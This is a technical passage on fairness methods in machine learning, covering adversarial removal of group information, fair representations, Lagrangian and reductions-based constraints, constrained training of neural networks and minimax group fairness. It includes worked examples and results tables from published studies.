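Defenders of removal can reply that the bound applies only to demographic parity. Zhao and colleagues, who train one adversary for each true label, proved that the bound falls to zero if, among cases with the same label, the representation has the same distribution in both groups. A perfect classifier is then possible again. Their method also can't widen the demographic-parity gap beyond the difference in base rates. In the version of Adult they used, the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income could differ by at most 19.6 percentage points.

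Equal error rates require something further. When equalized odds holds,

accuracy gap = |b₀ − b₁| × |false-positive rate − false-negative rate|

Zhang and colleagues' debiased model had an overall false-positive rate of 6.8% and a false-negative rate of 43.7%. The formula gives a gap of 7.0 points, close to the 7.3 that remained between men and women. To close such a gap, a classifier has to bring these two rates closer together. The balanced error that Zhao and colleagues minimise encourages this by giving them equal weight.

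On Adult, an imbalanced dataset, only their method equalised the groups' error rates. Every other method they tested left an accuracy gap of around 12 points. Their method lost accuracy because only about a quarter of people in Adult have high incomes, so a small rise in the false-positive rate added more mistakes than a large fall in the false-negative rate prevented.

They also used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The labels are nearly balanced, with base rates of 40.0% for white defendants and 52.9% for Black defendants. Among the methods that remove group information, theirs had the best trade-off on COMPAS, but the summed error grew for all of them as the adversary's weight increased.

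### When the link to the group disappears

In the cases so far, the test data resembled the training data. Removing group information is easier to justify when group and label are linked in the training data but not where people will use the classifier.

Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with a certain disease and 20% of patients without it. The training data have equal numbers of older and younger patients, of whom 40% and 10% have the disease. A classifier that knows each patient's age does best to diagnose older patients with a shadow and no younger patients at all, because only 31% of younger patients with a shadow are ill. A classifier without information about age does best to diagnose everyone with a shadow. Their errors depend on how common the disease is at deployment:

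| Share with the disease at deployment | Classifier | Error, older | Error, younger | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of older, 10% of younger | uses age | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% of older, 10% of younger | no age information | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% of both | uses age | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 25% of both | no age information | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the base rates stay as they were in training, removing age doubles the error for younger patients without reducing it for older ones, an outcome called levelling down. But if the difference in base rates came only from how the hospital collected its cases and disappears at deployment, removing age lowers the worst-group error from 25% to 20%.

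The choice of adversary matters here, as it does with the backgrounds in Waterbirds. In the training data, the classifier without age information diagnoses 44% of older patients and 26% of younger ones. An adversary for demographic parity would penalise this gap, but one for equalized odds would not.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, give a general causal account of when removal can work. They divide the features of an input into those that the disease causes and those that group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the pixels of the lesion and the pigmentation of the skin. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label for someone who already knows the disease features. This can fail in three basic ways:

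- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group, as in the X-ray example.
- **Presentation:** the disease looks different in one group, perhaps because doctors diagnose its members at a later stage.
- **Annotation:** the people who label the data apply different standards to different groups, for instance because the groups attend different hospitals.

No one can tell from the data alone whether such a difference is an artefact. Some diseases really are more common in one sex or age group, and a classifier that ignores this discards useful evidence. Jones and colleagues leave it to experts in the relevant field to judge which differences are artefacts.

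The proof assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Removal counts as effective if it takes out group information that ordinary training would have kept, and as harmless if the representation keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the test labels. A well-trained ordinary model keeps group information only if it helps to predict the training labels, so removal can be effective only when the training data are biased. If group information also helps to predict the test labels, removing it discards useful information, so removal can be harmless only when the test data are unbiased. Removal therefore cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data share a distribution, because they are then either both biased or both unbiased.

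The proof assumes that ordinary training picks out exactly the features that matter. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model with too little data may learn irrelevant group information, and that removing it might then help even if the distribution doesn't change. They doubt that this matters for large models trained on large datasets, but the worst-off group may have few cases even in a large dataset. The proof also covers only the total information lost, not which group loses it. In the X-ray example with stable base rates, error rose only for the younger patients, who were the better-off group.

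In their experiments, they do report results for each group separately. They used five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, which gave eleven combinations of a dataset with a sensitive attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions by altering half of one group's positive training cases, which they blurred in one version, deleted in another and relabelled as negative in the third. For every version, they trained an ordinary network, an adversarial one and a conditional adversarial one of the kind Zhao and colleagues proposed, with five seeds each, making 660 runs in total.

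When both training and test data were unaltered, the adversarial network's accuracy was equal to or lower than the ordinary network's for both groups in all eleven combinations. When only the training data were biased, it improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only if the bias came from blurring and the dataset was one where a network could easily tell the groups apart. It helped little when the bias came from deleted or mislabelled cases. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially reduced accuracy for both. The conditional version showed the same pattern.

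Jones and colleagues suggest that when group features are faint, they overlap more with the features of the disease, so adversarial training damages both. This might also explain why removal had worked in earlier studies of artificially coloured digits but failed on a more complex image benchmark. However, blurring half of one group's positive images is a crude imitation of real bias. A realistic test would need biased training data and unbiased test data, but the paper points out that anyone with unbiased data could train on them instead.

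### Whether the information is really gone

These arguments assume that removal works as intended. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) gave an early warning that it may not. Elazar and Goldberg trained small language networks, each on about 160,000 tweets, to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. Meanwhile, an adversary with gradient reversal tried to guess the tweet author's race (estimated from dialect and location), gender or age. Both values of each attribute were equally common, so random guessing would be right half the time.

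During training, the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50%, as if the information had gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary and on the same tweets, to guess the attribute from the frozen representation. In the test with sentiment and race, the adversary had been right 49.0% of the time and the new classifier was right 56.0% of the time. The results for all four tests were:

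| Task | Attribute | Recovered without an adversary | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of another user | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of another user | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of another user | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed about half of the recoverable information about race but little of the information about gender. On new tweets, a new classifier recovered race even more often, 59.7% of the time in the sentiment test. It probably did better than the adversary because it was trained on a fixed network, whereas the adversary was trained on one that changed at every step. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

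The networks of 2018 were small by later standards, but a much larger study reached a similar conclusion. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on six tabular datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and two from Folktables. They split each dataset into training and test data in 15 ways and tried 11 settings of the balance between accuracy and fairness, fitting about 225,000 models in total. They then searched the representations for group information with AutoML, software that tries many kinds of classifier and keeps the best, which took another 110,000 fits. Earlier studies had usually tried only a few classifiers.

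How much the search recovered depended on the type of method. AutoML did little better than chance at strong fairness settings on methods that add randomness to the representation or round its values to a few levels. The other methods, including the adversarial classifier with gradient reversal, compute a precise, repeatable representation, and AutoML stayed well above chance on them at many or all settings.

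Cerrato and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They prove that a network with unlimited numerical precision keeps all the group information in its input if every layer maps different inputs to different outputs. This holds however close together the outputs for different groups are. The proof doesn't cover networks that use randomness, rounding or ReLU, a common activation function that sets all negative values to zero, but an adversarial classifier with ReLU did not consistently remove the information either. The theorem also doesn't establish how easily a practical classifier could find the remaining information, which is why the AutoML results matter.

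On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier treated the groups fairly equally at strong settings even though its representation still contained information about ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest this may be because the final layer was a weak predictor. When group and label are correlated, a classifier that predicts poorly also tends to treat the groups more alike, but this kind of parity does not help the worst-off group.

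Leftover group information does not in itself raise anyone's error, and in the X-ray example with stable base rates it lowered one group's error. It matters most when a developer has promised that the information is gone.

### Representations for unknown users

In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) describe the aim of fair representations as a dataset that other parties could in principle use without any risk of unequal outcomes. This promise is the main reason to work on representations. They also warn that users with more powerful models than the original adversary may recover the sensitive attribute, as AutoML later did. Cerrato and colleagues consider providing such a dataset the only advantage still unique to fair representations. For a single classifier, they think simpler and better-understood methods may be preferable.

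*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose teams all want to use the same sensitive records, a case much like the data owner in Madras and colleagues. Checking every team's model could be very expensive, but if one trusted team first turns the records into a representation, the company has to check only that representation.

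Some methods can certify this. FARE, for example, sorts people with a decision tree and represents each person only by the leaf they reach. When the tree has few enough leaves, FARE can calculate an upper limit on the demographic-parity gap of any classifier that uses the representation. This does not limit either group's error. A tree with a single leaf would reduce the gap to zero, but its representation would be useless for prediction because it would be the same for everyone.

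A shared representation also has to be useful for tasks that its makers did not foresee, and Pouget and colleagues argue that researchers rarely check this. Most studies evaluate a representation on the task it was trained on, so a method could score just as well by reducing each person to its yes-or-no prediction for that task. Pouget and colleagues' benchmark, TransFair, adds four further tasks to each of two datasets. One has census records for 183,896 Californians, with sex as the attribute, and the other has 218,415 health records, with age above or below 60 as the attribute. Some of the new tasks are close to the training task and others are almost unrelated. In the census data, for instance, the label for earnings agrees with the training label for 86.3% of people, and the label for weeks worked agrees for 54.5%, where 50% would mean no relation.

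The TransFair evaluation covered FARE and four other methods, none of them the gradient-reversal classifier. All five worked reasonably well on tasks close to the training task and much less well on the others. On some of the health tasks, classifiers trained on the supposedly fair representations had larger demographic-parity gaps than a classifier trained on the raw data. FARE reached a reasonable balance between accuracy and parity on each task when it could train on that task's own labels, so the tasks themselves did not cause the poor results. These results are less encouraging than LAFTR's on later insurance tasks. But TransFair did not include LAFTR, and it measures demographic parity and overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which groups' errors changed.

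Pouget and colleagues then replaced the training task with a reconstruction error, which rewards a representation for preserving the whole input, much like the decoder of Edwards and Storkey. FARE improved significantly on tasks only weakly related to the original one, but did worse on those closest to it. The two other methods they tried this on improved only slightly, and on some of the health tasks their representations were still not useful.

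## Training under fairness constraints

A fairness constraint sets a limit on how far groups may differ, and training then looks for the most accurate classifier within that limit. An adversary acts on whatever the classifier's output or representation gives away about the group, whereas a constraint can apply directly to a quantity the developer cares about, such as each group's loss. With two groups, the problem is:

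minimise over h: average loss(h)

subject to: −δ ≤ loss₂(h) − loss₁(h) ≤ δ

Here loss₁ and loss₂ are the average losses in groups 1 and 2, and the developer chooses δ. For more than two groups, Kliachkin and colleagues require each group's loss to lie within δ of the mean of the groups' losses.

Many other goals fit the same form. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) list demographic parity and equalized odds alongside goals they encountered in practice at Google. One of these, "not worse off", requires a new classifier to be at least as accurate in every group as the one it replaces. Another requires a minimum accuracy in every group. They note that when some groups are much easier to classify than others, only a degenerate classifier may be able to satisfy a requirement of equal rates, a problem that requiring a minimum accuracy avoids.

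### The Lagrangian as a game

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which multiplies each constraint by a number called a multiplier and adds the result to the loss. If group 2 has the higher loss, only the upper limit matters, and the Lagrangian is

L(w, λ) = average loss(w) + λ × (loss₂(w) − loss₁(w) − δ)

where w stands for the classifier's weights and λ, which cannot be negative, is the multiplier. Training then resembles a game between two players. One player changes w to lower L, and the other changes λ to raise it. While the gap exceeds δ, the bracket is positive and λ grows, so the first player gains more and more by shrinking the gap. Once the gap is below δ, the bracket is negative and λ falls back towards zero.

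Suppose a classifier has a single weight w. Group 1, with 80% of the cases, has a loss of w², and group 2, with 20%, has a loss of (1 − w)². Ordinary training settles at w = 0.2, where the losses are 0.04 and 0.64. The developer sets δ = 0.2. With a step size of 0.5 for λ and 0.25 for w, each step does the following:

λ ← λ + 0.5 × (gap − 0.2), but never below zero

w ← w − 0.25 × (2w − 0.4 − 2λ)

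The bracket in the second line is the gradient of L with respect to w. The gap starts at 0.6, which is 0.4 over the limit, so λ rises from 0 to 0.2. The gradient is then −0.4, and w moves to 0.3. In the second step the gap is 0.2 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.3. The gradient is again −0.4, and w moves to 0.4.

| | w | λ | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Average loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
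| Start | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| After step 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| After step 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The classifier now meets the constraint exactly, but λ is still too high and pushes w to 0.45 in the next step. After more overshooting in both directions, training settles at w = 0.4 and λ = 0.2.

Rearranging the Lagrangian shows what λ does to each group:

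L = (0.8 − λ) × loss₁ + (0.2 + λ) × loss₂ − λδ

At λ = 0.2, the two groups' losses have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, as if group 2 were twice its real size. But if λ rose above 0.8, the weight on group 1 would turn negative, and training would lower L by making predictions for group 1 worse. This can happen when group 2's loss cannot fall far enough, for example because its labels are noisy, since λ keeps rising for as long as the gap exceeds the limit. The result is levelling down. (A ceiling on each group's own loss avoids this, because it can only add weight to a group.)

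### When no single model satisfies both players

Training settles in this example because both losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, in w. Neural networks' losses are not convex, and Cotter and colleagues show that the game may then have no resting point. Suppose training can reach only two models from the first section's table of invented examples. Model A is wrong about 10% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, for an average error of 12%. Model B is wrong about 20% of both. If the limit on the gap is 5 points, the Lagrangian in percentage points is 12 + 5λ for A and 20 − 5λ for B. Below λ = 0.8, A has the lower value but breaks the limit, so λ rises. Above 0.8, B has the lower value and a gap well within the limit, so λ falls again and training keeps switching between the two models indefinitely.

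Cotter and colleagues address this by keeping several models and choosing one at random for each case. An even mix of A and B has an average error of 16%, with 15% for group 1 and still 20% for group 2. The gap is exactly 5 points, so the mix satisfies the constraint, but it doesn't help the worse-off group.

### Constraints on rates that have no gradient

Laws and policies usually concern rates, such as the share of each group approved for a loan, rather than losses. A rate, like a count of mistakes, changes only when somebody's score crosses the decision threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

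One classic answer does without that gradient. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes cost more than others. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can solve these, whether or not it uses gradients. Each round has four steps:

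1. The program sets the multiplier of constraint k to λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)), where θₖ grows with the total amount by which earlier models have broken that constraint, and B caps the sum of the multipliers.
2. It turns the multipliers into an extra cost for positive predictions in groups that receive too many, and a discount in groups that receive too few.
3. The learning algorithm trains a new model on the reweighted cases.
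4. The program adds the model to its collection. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its choice.

For demographic parity on Adult, where about two-thirds of people are men, suppose the models so far predict a high income for too many men. If the extra cost for men is 0.2, the discount for women is 0.4, because the adjustments have to average zero over everybody. The costs are then:

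| Person | Cost of predicting low | Cost of predicting high | Weight | Label used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, high income | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | high |
| Man, low income | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | low |
| Woman, high income | 1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | high |
| Woman, low income | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | low |

Each person's training label is the prediction with the lower penalty, and their weight is the difference between the two penalties. Predicting "low" for a woman with a high income now counts 1.75 times as much as making the same error for a man. If the discount were above 1, predicting "high" for a woman with a low income would have the lower penalty, so the program would change her training label to "high".

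The finished classifier picks one model from the collection at random for each person. Two people with identical records can therefore receive different decisions, so Chen and colleagues' objection to randomised predictions in clinical tasks applies here. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that returns a single model by trying a grid of multiplier values. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six respectively, and they found that searching these larger grids took too much computation.

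"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" tested the randomised version of its method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on Adult, COMPAS, records of 20,649 law students and Dutch census data on 60,420 people. Within statistical uncertainty, it matched or beat methods that alter the training data and Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting output thresholds. Almost all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, and the largest relative rise in error was on the Dutch data. These comparisons report only overall error and the size of the fairness violation, so they don't show whether any group's error fell.

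Cotter and colleagues keep gradient-based training and use a smooth substitute for the rate only when updating the classifier's weights w, because that step requires a gradient. They use the true rate to update the multiplier λ, because that step requires only the amount of the violation, which a program can count.

Earlier methods used a stand-in for both, which can distort the limit. A common choice, the hinge, counts each person as max(0, 1 + score), where a positive score means a positive prediction. Somebody with a score of 3 counts as 4 positive predictions instead of 1, so a limit on the hinge total can be far stricter than the same limit on real predictions. On a bank-marketing dataset, one version of the all-hinge method produced a classifier that gave everybody the more common label.

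Training with the true rates still produces a long sequence of models. A short linear programme then finds the best mix of them, which requires at most m + 1 models for m constraints. The even mix of A and B above has one constraint and two models. In the non-convex case, the proof that the result is nearly optimal assumes a perfect solver for the model's update, but practical training uses ordinary gradient steps instead.

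One of their tests used constraints to protect the worst-off group. A Google classifier decides whether a search query calls for a map, and the constraints required the new version to be at least as accurate as the old one in each of ten regions. Trained without constraints on 420,000 queries, the new classifier had a test error of 31.0%, and its accuracy in the worst-affected region was 3.2 points below the old one's. With the constraints, the test error was 30.0% and the worst shortfall was 1.8 points. The best mix of models contained only one model, so the classifier did not have to randomise.

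### Constraints compared with fixed penalties

A simpler approach fixes the multiplier in advance and minimises

average loss + λ × unfairness

GapReg, a common baseline, measures unfairness as the absolute difference between two groups' average predicted scores. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* lists this difference as the standard penalty for demographic parity. The software library Fairret provides several smooth penalties, including one for differences in accuracy.

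Two groups can have the same average score but receive positive predictions at different rates. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.5, while half of group 2 has 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so GapReg's penalty is zero, but a threshold of 0.6 gives positive predictions to half of group 2 and nobody in group 1. Other penalties, including the one that *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* proposes, compare the groups' full score distributions.

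In the one-weight example above, a fixed penalty with λ = 0.2 leads to the same classifier as the constraint. But the developer would have to find 0.2 by trial and error, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts λ to that value during training. Sometimes no fixed penalty gives the permitted gap of 5 points. If training can reach only models A and B, the gap is 10 points for every λ below 0.8 and zero for every λ above it.

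Cotter and colleagues argue for constraints because a limit, unlike a penalty weight, has an absolute meaning. A requirement to find 80% of the positive cases in India means the same thing whether it is the only requirement or one of a hundred, whereas penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways.

Kliachkin and colleagues measured how sensitive results are to the penalty weight. They trained networks five times at each weight, using Fairret's accuracy penalty and ACSIncome data from Oklahoma. They then checked the loss and the gap between two racial groups' losses on validation data. The limit on the gap was 0.005.

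| Penalty weight | Average loss | Amount over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

The loss rose by more than a quarter between weights of 2 and 3. At a weight of 4, it was close to the loss of an untrained network, about 0.7, so the network had learned almost nothing. A developer would have to repeat the search for a suitable weight on each new dataset.

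Constraints also need tuning, because the developer must choose the limit and then set the step sizes of the algorithm that enforces it. With the switching subgradient method, one such algorithm, halving the constraint step size reduced the loss from 0.626 to 0.469 but raised the average violation from zero to 0.018, so the method is as sensitive to its step size as a penalty method is to its weight. Augmented Lagrangian methods were less sensitive, with losses between 0.422 and 0.456 across twelve settings, although their violations ranged from 0.007 to 0.028.

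Cotter and colleagues warn against limits such as "no group's false-positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate". Training can loosen this limit by raising the overall rate, which widens the gap the limit allows. They prefer a fixed margin in percentage points.

The reductions approach is better documented than the adversarial methods. Defrance and colleagues found its fairness guarantee in the reference documentation of both AIF360 and Fairlearn. Expert readers have to infer the guarantees of Fairret and the adversarial methods.

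### Four algorithms for neural networks

Constrained training is hard for neural networks because their losses are not convex, common activation functions such as ReLU have kinks where no gradient exists, and each step uses only a small random batch, so both the loss and the constraint violation are noisy estimates. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the recent algorithms and found none with a convergence guarantee that covers all three conditions. They tested four that come close, all of which limit differences in loss rather than in error rates, because losses change continuously.

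**The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM)** adds a squared term to the ordinary Lagrangian:

average loss + λ × violation + (ρ/2) × violation²

The squared term penalizes large violations heavily from the start, before λ has grown. Its gradient contains the violation multiplied by the violation's own gradient. Estimating both from the same batch would correlate their errors and make the product wrong on average, so the method uses two separate samples.

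**SSL-ALM**, the smoothed version, keeps a second copy of the weights, z, and after each step moves it part of the way towards the current weights, w. It adds (μ/2) × (distance between w and z)² to the objective to discourage sudden changes in w. The original theory covers only linear constraints, and constraints on a neural network's losses are not linear.

**The switching subgradient method** estimates the constraint violation on a batch at each step. If the violation is below a small tolerance, the step lowers the average loss. Otherwise, it lowers the violation. The tolerance shrinks during training, and the method uses no multipliers.

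**Stochastic Ghost** solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the direction that lowers the loss most while keeping a straight-line approximation of the constraints within a relaxed limit. A direction computed from a single batch is wrong on average, because the solution doesn't vary in proportion to the noise in the data. The method therefore draws a random number N, solves the problem on a batch of 2^(N+1) cases and on each half of that batch, and subtracts the average of the two half-batch solutions from the full-batch solution. It divides this difference by the probability of drawing N and adds the solution from a single case. The resulting directions are correct on average, but a rare draw can produce a very large step. With Kliachkin and colleagues' setting, N = 5 comes up about 3% of the time and multiplies the difference by 32.

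*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) instead puts the constraint inside the network. It adds a final layer that replaces a batch's raw predictions with the closest set that meets the fairness limit, for instance group averages no more than 0.05 apart. Training passes gradients through this layer, so the rest of the network adapts to it. In one set of experiments, accuracy was typically 2–5% higher, in relative terms, than with a projection baseline, and the gain over Lagrangian methods was larger. Because the layer adjusts the whole batch together, one person's prediction can depend on who else is in the batch.

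### Tests on census records

Kliachkin and colleagues ran their main comparison on the ACSIncome records of 17,917 people from Oklahoma. They divided people into white and non-white groups, removed race from the inputs, and limited the difference between the two groups' losses to 0.005. About 31% of the white group and 21% of the non-white group had high incomes. The network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They report that it had 194 parameters, but the connections between those two layers alone would number 2,048.

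The table gives each method's average and standard deviation on test data over ten training runs. A lower disparity means that the groups are closer to parity.

| Method | Error | Demographic-parity disparity | Equalized-odds disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.209 ± 0.019 | 0.098 ± 0.005 | 0.155 ± 0.015 |
| Fairret penalty | 0.211 ± 0.019 | 0.091 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.028 |
| ALM | 0.244 ± 0.007 | 0.058 ± 0.012 | 0.114 ± 0.014 |
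| SSL-ALM | 0.223 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.006 | 0.108 ± 0.018 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.212 ± 0.020 | 0.103 ± 0.018 | 0.168 ± 0.036 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.239 ± 0.020 | 0.086 ± 0.024 | 0.123 ± 0.059 |

SSL-ALM offers the best compromise here. It reduced the equalized-odds disparity by almost a third, well beyond the spread between runs. Its error was 1.4 points higher than that of ordinary training, which is about the size of that spread. Stochastic Ghost's equalized-odds disparity varied more than three times as much as SSL-ALM's, so a single run could look very good or worse than ordinary training.

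The switching subgradient method kept the groups' losses closest together during training, but its disparities on the test data were slightly higher than those of ordinary training. Its scores were bunched in the middle of the range, which Kliachkin and colleagues take as a sign that it had not reduced the loss properly. If everybody's score is close to 0.5, everybody's loss is close to 0.69, so the gap between the groups' losses almost disappears. The groups' decisions can still differ greatly, depending on which scores fall just above 0.5 and which just below.

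The results table reports parity and average error but not each group's error, so it doesn't show which group's predictions changed to lower SSL-ALM's disparity. If the rise in average error is real, the error of at least one group must have risen.

A second test used data from Virginia, divided people into five groups by marital status, and limited the gap between each group's loss and the mean to 0.05. Ordinary training broke the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. SSL-ALM, the switching subgradient method and Stochastic Ghost all brought the groups within the limit while reducing the loss. A fixed penalty on the same gaps also did this on the training data, but on the test data it eventually broke the limit for divorced people.

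The case for constraints over penalties is weaker here than in Oklahoma. On validation data, the fixed penalty at its best weight had a loss of 0.512 and exceeded the limit by only 0.001. The switching subgradient method had a loss of 0.519 with the same violation, and no setting of SSL-ALM had a loss below 0.530. Ordinary training had a loss of 0.432, so all three methods made the scores considerably less accurate to bring the groups together. The penalty's drawback was that its weight took work to find. A weight of 0.3 left a violation of 0.030, and a weight of 0.5 already raised the loss to 0.550.

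### Constraints that hold in training and fail on new data

A fairness constraint is enforced only on the training cases, so a classifier may violate it more on new cases. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this extra violation shrinks as a group gets larger, typically in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases in the group. A group with 100 training cases can therefore miss its limit by about ten times as much as a group with 10,000. For equalized odds, n includes only the group's cases with a given true label, so it is smaller.

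Cotter and colleagues report how far the worst-violated constraint was over its limit, both in training and on test data. For the version of their method that comes with the guarantee, the results on five datasets were:

| Dataset | Training cases | Constraints | Ordinary training, test | Constrained, training | Constrained, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map queries | 420,000 | 10 | 3.2 points | none | 1.8 points |
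| Adult | 34,189 | 4 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Bank marketing | 31,647 | 5 | 1.5 points | none | 0.2 points |
| Matching business listings | 11,560 | 19 | 23.6 points | none | 9.0 points |
| COMPAS | 4,320 | 4 | 10.8 points | under 0.1 points | 1.1 points |

On Adult, this version did no better on new data than ordinary training, although the other versions that used true rates exceeded the limit by at most 2.9 points. The good COMPAS figure may be luck, because the same classifier exceeded the limit by 8.5 points on the 612 validation cases.

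In the business task, a classifier decides whether two listings describe the same business, and most of the constraints required it to find 95% of true matches in each of 16 countries. The all-hinge method was stricter than necessary. This gave it a safety margin, so it violated the constraints by only 2.8 points on the test data, but it also raised the error to 25.4%, compared with 19.8% for the method that used true rates.

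A constraint on training errors can have no effect on a large network. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network fitted almost every training image, even in its worst group, and did poorly only on new images. It would have satisfied a one-point limit on the gap in training error between groups from the outset, so nothing would have made the constraint's multiplier grow.

Several methods are meant to make fairness constraints hold on new data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, fit the classifier's weights on one dataset and enforce the constraints on another, so that memorising the first does not satisfy the constraints. This leaves fewer cases for training, which is a problem when a group is small. Another option is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. *Residual-Controlled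 Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) does this to absorb the noise of small batches when training a system to rank items from two groups. Fair mixup is also meant to make parity carry over to new data. It penalises changes in the average prediction along a path of blended examples from one group to the other.

Theory can also support a looser fairness constraint. Agarwal and colleagues loosen the constraint during training, most of all for the smallest groups, because a chance imbalance in the sample could otherwise exclude the most accurate classifier that is truly fair. A developer who follows this advice accepts larger violations for the groups with the least data.

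### Many intersecting groups

These difficulties grow when the groups are combinations of attributes, such as divorced women over 60. Ten attributes with two values each have 1,024 full combinations, so the 14,333 training cases in the Oklahoma test would average 14 people per combination. If 30% of people receive a positive prediction, a rate measured on 14 people has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, far larger than any limit a developer would want to set. Including groups that leave some attributes open, such as all women over 60, brings the total number of groups to 59,048.

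Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, therefore reject the simple approach of treating every combination as a separate group. They build on earlier work by Kearns and colleagues, who set up a game between a learner, which trains the classifier, and an auditor, which searches for the subgroup that the classifier treats most unequally and changes the learner's task accordingly. The auditor scores each subgroup by

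(its share of the population) × |overall positive rate − its positive rate|

Weighting by subgroup size keeps the auditor from flagging chance differences in tiny subgroups, but it also gives those subgroups less protection. If the overall rate of positive predictions is 30%, a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population and never receives a positive prediction scores 0.003 (0.01 × 0.30). A subgroup that makes up 20% of the population and has a rate of 28% scores 0.004 (0.20 × 0.02), so it counts as more serious. A companion measure for false positives is weighted the same way.

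Němeček and colleagues replace the auditor with mixed-integer optimisation, which can find the worst subgroup with certainty, though the search time can grow exponentially. Training starts without subgroup constraints. Whenever the solver finds a candidate classifier, the program looks for its worst subgroup, adds a constraint for that subgroup if it exceeds the limit, and solves the problem again. Fewer than ten constraints are often enough to bring every subgroup within the limit on the training data. The method trains small, readable models, not deep networks. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that some subgroups have too few cases to measure bias reliably, and that neglecting these subgroups is a shortcoming of the whole technical approach.

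## Minimising the worst group's loss directly

A classifier can meet a limit on the gap between groups by doing worse on the better-off one. Minimax training ignores the gap and looks for the classifier whose worst-off group is as well off as possible:

minimise over h: the largest loss_g(h) among all groups g

Of the three invented models in the first section's table, this rule picks model C, whose worst-group error is 17%. Without C, A and B would tie at 20%, although A makes half as many mistakes on group 1. Minimax Pareto fairness, a refinement by Martinez and colleagues, breaks such ties by considering only Pareto-optimal models. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does better on one group without doing worse on another. B is not Pareto optimal because A does better on group 1 and no worse on group 2.

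### How it differs from equalising losses

Minimax training often makes some groups' losses equal, even though that isn't its goal. As long as one group alone has the highest loss, training can usually lower that loss at the other groups' expense, until a second group's loss is equally high. Minimax training can leave the losses unequal when the group with the highest loss has reached the lowest loss that any available model can give it.

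Suppose a classifier has a single weight w. Group 1, with 80% of the cases, has a loss of w². Group 2 has a loss of 1.2 + (1 − w)², where the 1.2 comes from noise that no value of w can remove.

| Goal | w | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Average loss | Equivalent weights on groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.84 | 0.40 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Lowest maximum | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0 and 1 |
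| Equal losses | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | −0.1 and 1.1 |

Minimax training stops at w = 1, where group 2's loss is at its minimum. Making the two losses equal requires w = 1.1, where both are higher than at w = 1. The last column shows the weights for which minimising a weighted sum of the two losses gives the same w. For equal losses, group 1's weight is negative, so raising that group's loss lowers the weighted sum.

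Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that, in general, no group has a higher error under the minimax model than under a model that gives every group the same error. If that shared error is e, the minimax model's highest group error is at most e, because it minimises the highest group error. The argument assumes that both models come from the same set of candidates and that training finds the true optimum.

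Minimax training can still make the better-off group's loss much higher. In the example, group 1's loss rises from 0.04 to 1.00 so that group 2's can fall from 1.84 to 1.20.

### Group DRO step by step

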